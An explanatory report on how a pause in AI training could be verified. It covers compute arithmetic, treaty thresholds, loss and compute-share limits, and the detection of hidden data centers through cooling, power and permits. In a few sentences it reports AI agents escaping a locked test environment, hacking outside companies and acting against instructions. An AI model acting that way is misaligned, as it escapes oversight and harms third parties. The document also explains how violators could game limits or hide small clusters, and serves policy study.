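# Verifying a Pause in AI Training: Large Clusters, Small Clusters and Distributed Training

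## What a training pause is and what checking it involves

A training pause is an agreement among companies or states to stop training more capable artificial intelligence (AI) models for a fixed period or until some condition holds. Existing models would stay in use. Each party would want evidence that the others had stopped too, because a developer that kept training in secret could end the pause with a better model than anyone else's. Verification is the work of producing that evidence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by scientists who advise the United Nations but do not speak for it, defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another.

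Unlike a shutdown, a training pause can leave existing models in service, which causes much of the difficulty in verifying it. If they do stay in service, the data centers that run them stay on, and the same chips could train a successor. An inspector who finds a data center running therefore learns very little about whether it is training a new model.

### Training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training is the computation that sets or changes the weights. Inference runs a finished model without changing them, as when a chatbot answers a question.

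Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment. The training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, and is also training because it changes the weights. The model attempts tasks such as writing a program or proving a theorem, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

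Reinforcement learning is harder for an inspector to identify. The model uses inference to produce attempts, which are then graded, so a cluster running reinforcement learning can spend much of its time on work that looks, from outside, like serving customers.

### Chips, clusters and FLOP

Developers train models on AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Analysts usually compare hardware by converting it into "H100-equivalents", a unit based on the H100 chip that the American firm Nvidia introduced in 2022. A single chip would take too long to train a leading model, so developers link thousands of them into a cluster.

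The interconnect, the cables and switches that link the chips, matters almost as much as the chips. In pretraining, each group of chips processes its own share of the text and computes proposed changes to the weights. The groups normally merge these changes before the next step begins, perhaps seconds later, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. Inference tolerates slower links because one copy of a model can run on a small part of a cluster, and separate copies don't need to exchange data.

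The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and a chip's speed is a number of FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Four quantities give the total:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × time in seconds**

Peak speed is the figure the manufacturer quotes. Utilization is the fraction of it that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. An H100 has a peak of just under 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilization, a plausible figure for a large run, one day of 86,400 seconds comes to

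9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the kind of round number that appears in proposed thresholds, would take one H100 about 8,000 years. Ten thousand H100s would need about 290 days, and a hundred thousand would need a month.

A limit on cluster size alone does not cap the computation in a training run, because a violator can use fewer chips for longer. A verifier who knows only how many chips a site holds, and for how long, can calculate the most computation the site could have done by assuming 100% utilization, without seeing any code. For 1,000 H100s, the maximum is about 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP a day, and at that rate 10^26 FLOP takes more than three years. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so whoever writes the rule also has to specify the number format.

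### The verifier's three jobs

A verifier has to find every site with enough chips to matter, check what each site is doing, and keep newly made chips from reaching unmonitored sites.

To find sites, a verifier starts with the data centers that owners or governments declare, then looks for any they left out. Large clusters are easier to find than small ones. The processors alone in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts at full load, enough to power more than 50,000 American homes, while a few hundred chips fit in an ordinary server room.

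Confirming what a site is doing means telling an idle cluster from a busy one and, where the agreement permits inference, telling inference from training. The machines hold trade secrets and sometimes state secrets, so the operator will not freely hand over the logs. The UN Board describes this as a tradeoff between transparency and security, because even basic facts such as a site's location or computing capacity can reveal strategic information.

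Tracking chips limits how much training could happen at a site the search misses. Suppose the verifier knows how many chips factories have made and can account for all but 5,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, a hidden site with all the missing chips would need nearly 600 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Without such an account, a search that finds nothing proves little, because the verifier doesn't know how many chips could be hidden. The account also goes out of date quickly because factories keep making chips.

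### Why verifiers would count chips

A model depends on data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy a dataset onto a drive or memorize a training method, and no inspector can establish that a rival has deleted every copy. Inspectors also cannot determine what a finished model can do by examining its internals. The Board judges that interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, is still too weak to support such checks between parties.

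The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons why chips are better suited to inspection. Frontier training needs a great deal of compute, and the amount has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Large clusters need so much physical infrastructure that outsiders can monitor them more easily than data or code. Governments can withhold chips, unlike ideas. Inspectors can measure chips' speed, their memory and the links between them. Finally, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. This concentration does the most to make tracking realistic, because a count can start at a handful of factories. The first reason is the most likely to weaken, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations.

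The Board then outlines a reporting system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips checks for that notice before granting access. The Board considers this technically feasible, but it would mostly cover developers who are willing to report. A developer with its own chips wouldn't go through the check, and the Board points out that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction to get around hardware controls.

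The Board is more guarded about verification between rival states. These states would need hardware that detects tampering, audits by several countries to rule out secret backdoors, and a supply chain secure enough that nobody alters a chip before it is installed. Tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors could be added to existing equipment, but they record how much energy the chips use and how they communicate, and cannot verify what the chips compute. Chips with built-in verification might make that possible. Expert opinion on developing them ranges from an optimistic estimate of two years and tens of millions of dollars to the view that it is impossible.

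### Training runs and missile silos

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described the difficulty in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on AI systems that help to develop their own successors: "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos."

Anthropic compares detecting a training run with detecting a missile silo during the Cold War. A silo has only one purpose and takes a long time to build, and satellites can photograph it. This is how the United States and the Soviet Union checked the limits on missile launchers that they agreed in 1972. A training run is harder to detect because it has no distinctive shape to photograph, can be over in weeks, and uses the same chips and power supply as a legitimate business. Anthropic adds that the incentive to cheat quietly is enormous, because whoever continues while the others pause could inherit the lead. Its comparison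 concerns only detection, "a lower standard than verifiability".

Inspectors can still count illegal missiles after they are built and demand their destruction, but a finished model is a file that its owner can copy anywhere. The verifier therefore has to catch a training run before it ends, which means within a month for a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s.

Anthropic and the UN Board disagree less than they seem to, because the Board means that the hardware is detectable, while Anthropic is talking about the computation. A building that houses 100,000 AI chips is arguably no harder to spot than a silo, but what it computes is far easier to hide. The silo comparison is therefore strongest as an objection to checking declared sites that remain in use and to finding small hidden sites. It is much weaker as an objection to finding a secret giant cluster. Anthropic also cites the Intermediate-Range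 Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites, as proof that states can verify complex technology, but it worries that such systems took decades to build.

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein argues that Anthropic understated the barriers to a pause. Goldstein argues that enforcement would be infeasible without control over the chip supply chain, and that a global pause would be impossible without Beijing's cooperation. Anthropic never mentions China in its discussion of the problem.

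### How the question became practical

The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for a "public and verifiable" pause but did not say how to verify it. The leading laboratories did not pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

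By the summer of 2026 that objection was no longer convincing. Anthropic disclosed in its June essay that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. It also said it expected to slow down or pause if systems existed to verify that others had stopped, and if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates.

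In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signers acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone.

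In a September essay, Amodei adopted the petition's word, "pacing", and distinguished it from a halt in training. The plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei names verifying compliance as a challenge in the third step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explicitly rejected a full stop, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

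That fits poorly with the June offer, and better verification would resolve only part of the disagreement. If inspectors can show that an authoritarian state has stopped, there is less reason to fear that it will build advanced AI first. But even perfect verification would not address the arguments based on AI's benefits or on confidence that it can be built safely.

Governments have moved more slowly. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, China's foreign ministry confirmed in May 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to an intergovernmental AI dialogue. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that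 Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, and that the US kept chip export controls out of the talks. Days later the two governments agreed to the channel and to another round of dialogue by November, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify.

None of this amounts to a pause, even a preliminary one. The dialogue covers model testing and serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The AI result that Bessent singled out from Trump and Xi's November 19 meeting in Shenzhen was an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of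 military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how this would work. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A verifier would need both countries to count chips together, but for now chips are a means of competition between them. There is some movement in China, where Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, sees the AI industry finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

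## Wording a pause so that compliance can be measured

An agreement to stop training "more capable" models gives an inspector nothing to measure, because a model's capability is known only after the model exists and has been tested. The agreement has to limit something measurable instead. Existing proposals use five measures: whether the chips run at all, how fast a cluster can compute, how many FLOP go into one training run, how well the resulting model predicts text, and what share of a company's compute goes into improving its models. Rules that can be checked with less access tend to forbid more ordinary uses of the chips.

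### Switching the chips off

A ban on all use of AI chips is the easiest rule to check. The inspector checks whether the machines are drawing electricity and needs no access to code, logs or models. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) treat complete shutdown as a last resort that still works when all subtler checks leave doubt, since an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from one point.

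Shutting down the chips would also shut down every chatbot, coding assistant and research tool that runs on them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect an agreement to win more political support if inspectors can verify chip activity well enough for permitted work to continue. A state that abandons the agreement could also switch its chips back on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledge the worry that other states would then have little time to react. If the parties scrapped their chips and the supply chain behind them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft agreement doesn't require this because its drafters want existing models to remain usable.

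### Limiting the speed of a cluster

Cluster speed is nearly as easy to check. An inspector counts the chips, looks up their rated speed and traces the cables that link them. Two proposals from 2025 would limit cluster speed, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would ban speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s and require a license above 10^17. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both thresholds ten times higher. At the H100's 16-bit speed, the bans would start at about 10,000 and 100,000 chips, respectively.

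Both proposals also ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP, and dividing one limit by the other gives the shortest time in which a legal cluster could break the rule on totals:

Miotti: 10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^19 FLOP/s = 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years

Aguirre: 10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP/s = 10^7 seconds, or 116 days

Real clusters fall well short of full utilization, so inspectors would have more time than an estimate that assumes full utilization suggests. The extra time matters because a speed limit by itself doesn't restrict how long a legal cluster runs or whether it is used for training. Drafters also have to define where one cluster ends and the next begins, since two clusters that are each under the limit can exceed it together if a fast enough cable connects them.

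The burden on permitted use is moderate. Copies of a finished model don't need to exchange data, so an operator could serve the public from many small clusters. It would, however, have to divide networks that now link a whole site.

### Limiting the FLOP in a training run

Drafters favor a limit on total FLOP because it restricts the training run without restricting inference. The inspector needs logs that show how long the chips spent on the run and at what utilization, because a chip count gives only an upper bound on all the computation the chips did, including inference.

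Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or governing an international agreement. Four of them set a numerical limit on training compute. Three of these are named above, and the fourth is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The last column below shows how long 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization would take to reach each limit.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | License or monitoring from | Time to reach the ban on 10,000 H100s |
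|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |

The strictest compute limit is a thousandth of the loosest, and existing models fall between the two. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Their limit would prohibit training either model again.

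In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A looser ban, at 10^27 FLOP, would have stopped none of those models and would allow successors with ten times the compute. Under Miotti's and Aguirre's schemes, most of the restraint on today's laboratories would therefore have to come from the licensing authority, which could refuse a run above 10^25 FLOP.

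Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported that outsiders had long overestimated what the biggest models cost to train. If well-informed analysts can't estimate a run's FLOP from public evidence, verifying a FLOP limit requires somebody with access to the logs, or at least to a reliable count of the chips.

A limit on training FLOP misses much of the work that makes the next model better. Researchers test new methods in small experiments, each far below any threshold, and use existing models to generate training data, which counts as inference rather than training. A fixed limit also becomes less strict as algorithms improve, because developers can train a better model with the same compute.

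### A ban with a monitored band below it

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and inspectors monitor them. Smaller runs need no approval. Koopmanschap and Barten also list a ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP as part of the scheme. Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, chiefly reinforcement learning.

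These amounts of compute require little hardware. In about a month at 40% utilization, 10 H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP, 100 can perform 10^23, and 1,000 can perform 10^24.

A separate limit on post-training makes sense because a pause would leave existing models in service, and many of them were already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. If the count restarted from zero when work resumed on an old model, a developer could add nearly 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning to its best model. The lower limit cuts that by a factor of ten. It would need to be worded carefully, because a rule that counted only the computation used to update the weights would leave out the computation used to generate the model's attempts, which is much of the total in reinforcement learning.

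Inspectors in the monitored band also check that the developer uses only approved methods, for instance those on a fixed list. An unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

The draft restricts research as well as training, which is its most contentious part. Scher and colleagues argue that AI improves through both more compute and better algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. Compliance with a research ban can't be measured in FLOP, so the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Its drafters think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The draft exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

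The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, with a technical body to coordinate the restrictions and checks. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use, and no one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Each of the two countries could also verify compliance by its own means. Against states that stay out, the members would use export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions, and finally other ways to disrupt a dangerous project. The members could change the thresholds. The restrictions would last until certain conditions were met, including a record of success over several years in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend).

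Scher and colleagues set the thresholds low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and a limit that is too high could be catastrophic. They acknowledge that the agreement would mean losing benefits from better AI, ending the American lead, and possibly leaking secrets through inspections. They also accept that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and they propose reaching the agreement in stages.

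Their scheme controls training but lets existing models run, so it depends on stopping before a model exists that could do catastrophic harm or automate much of AI development. After that point, they think an agreement would have to control inference too, which requires more invasive inspection. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so the case for leaving inference free is weaker than it was when they wrote in 2025.

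### Limiting how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use pretraining loss, which measures the model instead of the computation, to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

To measure loss, a developer gives the model text that it did not see in training. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then over N tokens

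**loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p**

A lower loss is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of 0.69. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, would be 2. Log-perplexity is therefore the same as loss.

Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know which ones. The proposal was to set "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One example was a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning.

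The figures OpenAI published with the proposal give some support to the choice of metric. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the scores of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample from the company's own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. The sample is small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted a concern that the acceleration might be a measurement artifact, though he doubted it.

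The earlier, flat part of the curve is the larger problem for a pause. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining, although almost three years separate them. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A loss limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Kaplan made this the main objection in the December reply, using OpenAI's models as examples. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. Faisal reported that they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The difference in scores comes largely from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more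 capable o3. In Kaplan's view, a low loss shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss doesn't show that it is weak.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, a developer could easily comply with the limit by adjusting training to worsen the figure without weakening the model. Keeping the inspector's test text secret would prevent a developer from spoiling the score on one known sample, but not from worsening it on text in general.

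Kaplan also worries that if pretraining were capped, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of producing models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practices, and 凤凰网 reported Anthropic's evidence that defective ones had contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlighted another point in Anthropic's reply, that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

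Loss is an average per token, so it can't be compared directly between companies that divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token and makes them look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. One way to adjust is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Differences in test data are harder to remove, because each company now uses its own text.

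A loss limit does not restrict the use of models already in service and, unlike a FLOP limit, it accounts for better algorithms. But to measure the loss, an inspector needs the model as it was before reinforcement learning. A developer that hides a training run will not hand over the resulting model for testing, so a loss limit can only work among developers who already allow inspections.

Kaplan would keep loss as a measure, alongside the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify the figures. These measures come closer to what people fear, but the parties would have to agree on how to design the tests for each one.

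### Limiting the share of compute spent on capabilities

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes regulating what a company does with its chips. The company could keep all of them running but would have to shift most from improving models to other work, such as serving customers. In the paper's example, a company without limits devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. Another 2% serves customers but also feeds into training, so it counts toward capabilities and brings that total to 66%. Under the limit, the capabilities total drops to 20% and the customers' share rises to 51%.

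The accounting starts with a database in which the company logs every workload and the GPU-hours it used (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). The other details depend on the type of work:

- For research and development, the log names the owner and holds the code and datasets. It also links each job to the AI agent that started it and to any jobs or agents that it started in turn.
- For inference, the log gives the user's access key, the model and the number of tokens, and notes whether the output feeds into training. It includes the transcript unless the company has promised the customer not to retain data.
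- For monitoring, it adds a link to the workload under observation.

Next the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much hardware stood idle. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the workloads. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, data generation, training, and the internal inference that supports them. Reinforcement learning therefore counts in full, including the attempts that a narrow FLOP rule might leave out.

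The company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. An outside auditor would check the result. Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to appear where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers and later in financial reports.

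They don't think this basic version would hold up against a company under real pressure to cheat. Two of the loopholes that worry them most are using compute outside the company's accounts and labeling capabilities work as something harmless. They estimate that extra auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even with such a company. This figure is a projection for a system that has only been proposed.

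An error of 6% is easily small enough to confirm that a company has gone from 66% to 20%, but far too large to confirm a full stop. If a company has a million H100-equivalents, an error of 6% of the total leaves 60,000 of them unexplained. At 40% utilization, those would pass 10^24 FLOP in half a day and 10^26 FLOP in seven weeks.

A limit set as a share of compute also doesn't cap the absolute amount. If the company's stock of chips grew 3.3-fold, 20% of the new total would equal 66% of the old, and capabilities research would be back at its original level. A long pause would therefore need a cap in H100-equivalents as well. Customers lose nothing under this rule, but the company has to open far more of its records than under any other, since the auditor sees code, datasets and, in many cases, transcripts.

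### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, according to a passage from Amodei's second essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident prompted the delay, whereas the training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in 2026 came after agents at both companies had taken real-world actions against instructions (Fortune, 2026).

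The delay applied to one pretraining run. Research and development continued, and delaying pretraining does not by itself restrict reinforcement learning on older models or service to customers.

An outsider could confirm very little of this. Chips that would have trained the new model could move to other work, so a power meter at the fence might show no change. A run that has not begun has a FLOP count of zero, but only someone with the logs can see that. No one can test the new model's loss, because there is no new model. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and turned to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick. The independent evaluators who Amodei says Anthropic has begun to embed in the company are probably best placed to check. The accounts that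 Dean and Larsen propose would also help, because they would record what the chips did in November and December. If the chips went to experiments on better training methods, the capabilities share would not have fallen.

Forecasters expect little from the delay because research and development continue during it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports results from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the delay, though the group thinks this slightly understates the effect. A run that starts in January can use what researchers have learned since November, and their experiments can use the run's chips in the meantime, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

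In the same model, a different rule matters more. It requires a company to wait before using a new AI model for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout the period of rapid automation would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends as law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. An inspector would have to establish when a model finished training and when it was first used for research. Dean and Larsen suggest using their workload logs for this, since each entry for internal inference lists the model and links to any research jobs it launched.

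## Finding data centers: why large clusters stand out and small ones do not

Workload logs and FLOP counts help only at data centers the verifier knows about, and a party breaking the pause would probably train at an undeclared one. Whether a search can find that site depends mostly on how many chips the forbidden training run needs.

### How big a hidden site would be

Suppose the violator wants the new model within 100 days and uses H100s at 40% utilization on 16-bit numbers. Each chip then performs about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, so the number of chips needed is the size of the run divided by that figure. The last column compares the power with the 1.2 kW that an average American household uses.

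| Training run | H100-equivalents needed | Power at 1 kW each | Households using as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.29 MW | 240 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | 2,400 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | 24,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW | 240,000 |

The figure of 1 kW covers the chip and its share of the server. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) starts from the H100's rating of 700 watts. A server with eight of these chips is rated at 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip, because it also powers ordinary processors, memory and fans. Real jobs run at about 80% of the server's rating, or about 1 kW per chip. Cooling adds another 30% to 110%. At Parshall's working value of 60%, the electricity meter would register 1.6 kW per chip, and the largest run in the table would draw about 460 MW.

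Newer chips need less power for the same computation. One of Nvidia's recent liquid-cooled servers is rated at about 0.66 kW per H100-equivalent, according to Parshall, roughly half the H100's figure. The gain is smaller for whole sites. Epoch AI, a research group that maps AI data centers from public information, estimates that the largest one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents on 1,246 MW, excluding cooling, or 0.84 kW each. At these rates, the 10^27 run would need between 190 and 245 MW instead of 290, a small saving compared with the tenfold steps between the rows.

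A violator who can wait needs far fewer chips. Parshall uses a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

**T = 1 / (growth in hardware value + growth in algorithmic efficiency + growth in spending)**

Each growth rate is a continuous rate per year, and hardware value means performance per dollar. If a run lasts longer than T, someone who starts later with better chips and methods will finish first. At today's rates of progress, T is about four and a half months. Parshall assumes that under a strict agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, hardware would improve by 6% a year and algorithms by 50%, while spending would grow by 3%. Converted to continuous rates, these sum to about 0.49, so T is about two years.

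A training run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 20,000 H100s rather than 290,000 if it can take two years and uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit. Under the same conditions, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 2,000. A pause that slows progress therefore makes it worthwhile to train slowly at a small site, and small sites are the hardest to find.

### Cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually outside the building or on the roof. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this equipment changes with size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, which is economical only above 5 to 10 MW. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling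 tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks out of place.

A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, long metal boxes that also sit on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-meter container, and its outdoor cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings.

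Epoch AI uses cooling equipment both to recognize AI data centers and to estimate their size. According to its *Methodology*, analysts look for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators along the building, and an electrical substation nearby. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. The analysts then count and measure the fans and use a statistical model to convert the measurements into cooling capacity. They use that capacity to estimate the site's power, and then the number of chips.

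The estimates agree fairly well with other figures. On one building at Google's site in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Where Epoch had another estimate to compare, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. But analysts have to identify the type of cooling correctly. When they mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

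Analysts can count cooling units even at sites not far above 10 MW. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a 16 MW site with about 20,000 H100-equivalents. Seventeen cooling units are visible on the roof of a building that is still under construction.

Many of Amazon's data centers are an exception, because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside. One of them, the site described in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, has an estimated 818,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch still found it, using permits and other reports as well as images. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building. For now, an inspector can't treat the absence of obvious cooling equipment as proof that a large building contains no AI chips.

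Infrared images add evidence about whether a site is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling never stop. Ordinary color images can sometimes also show that a site is running. In Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, analysts saw colored streaks left by spinning fans in an image of the Virginia site and judged that one building was operating.

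Aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side and show details a few centimeters across. They help most with medium-sized sites, where the type of cooling unit is hard to make out from orbit. But they show only the outside, and a government can refuse to let them fly. Satellites can photograph a site without the government's consent, so they are the natural first tool for checking on a rival.

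### Construction, permits, purchases and staff

Analysts are most likely to notice a large data center during construction. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) reach the same conclusion about seabed data centers in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* Satellites would be unlikely to detect the heat of a working underwater site, but they could photograph the shipyards and cable-laying vessels used to build it. On land, the first sign is cleared ground, which is visible in free, low-resolution images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. Roofs, substations and cooling units appear later.

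Large data centers also take a long time to build, which gives a verifier time to react. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the largest sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW after construction starts. A training run may last only 100 days, so a verifier who watches for construction has much longer to react than one who waits for the chips to start running. Smaller clusters give less warning, because a few hundred chips can go into an existing building.

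Large sites also leave documents. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each. Epoch's analysts use this to estimate the power of the whole site, although the largest AI data centers increasingly install less backup than they would need at full load. On-site gas turbines need a permit too. Only some local governments put these documents online, and a state hiding a data center from a rival would presumably not publish them.

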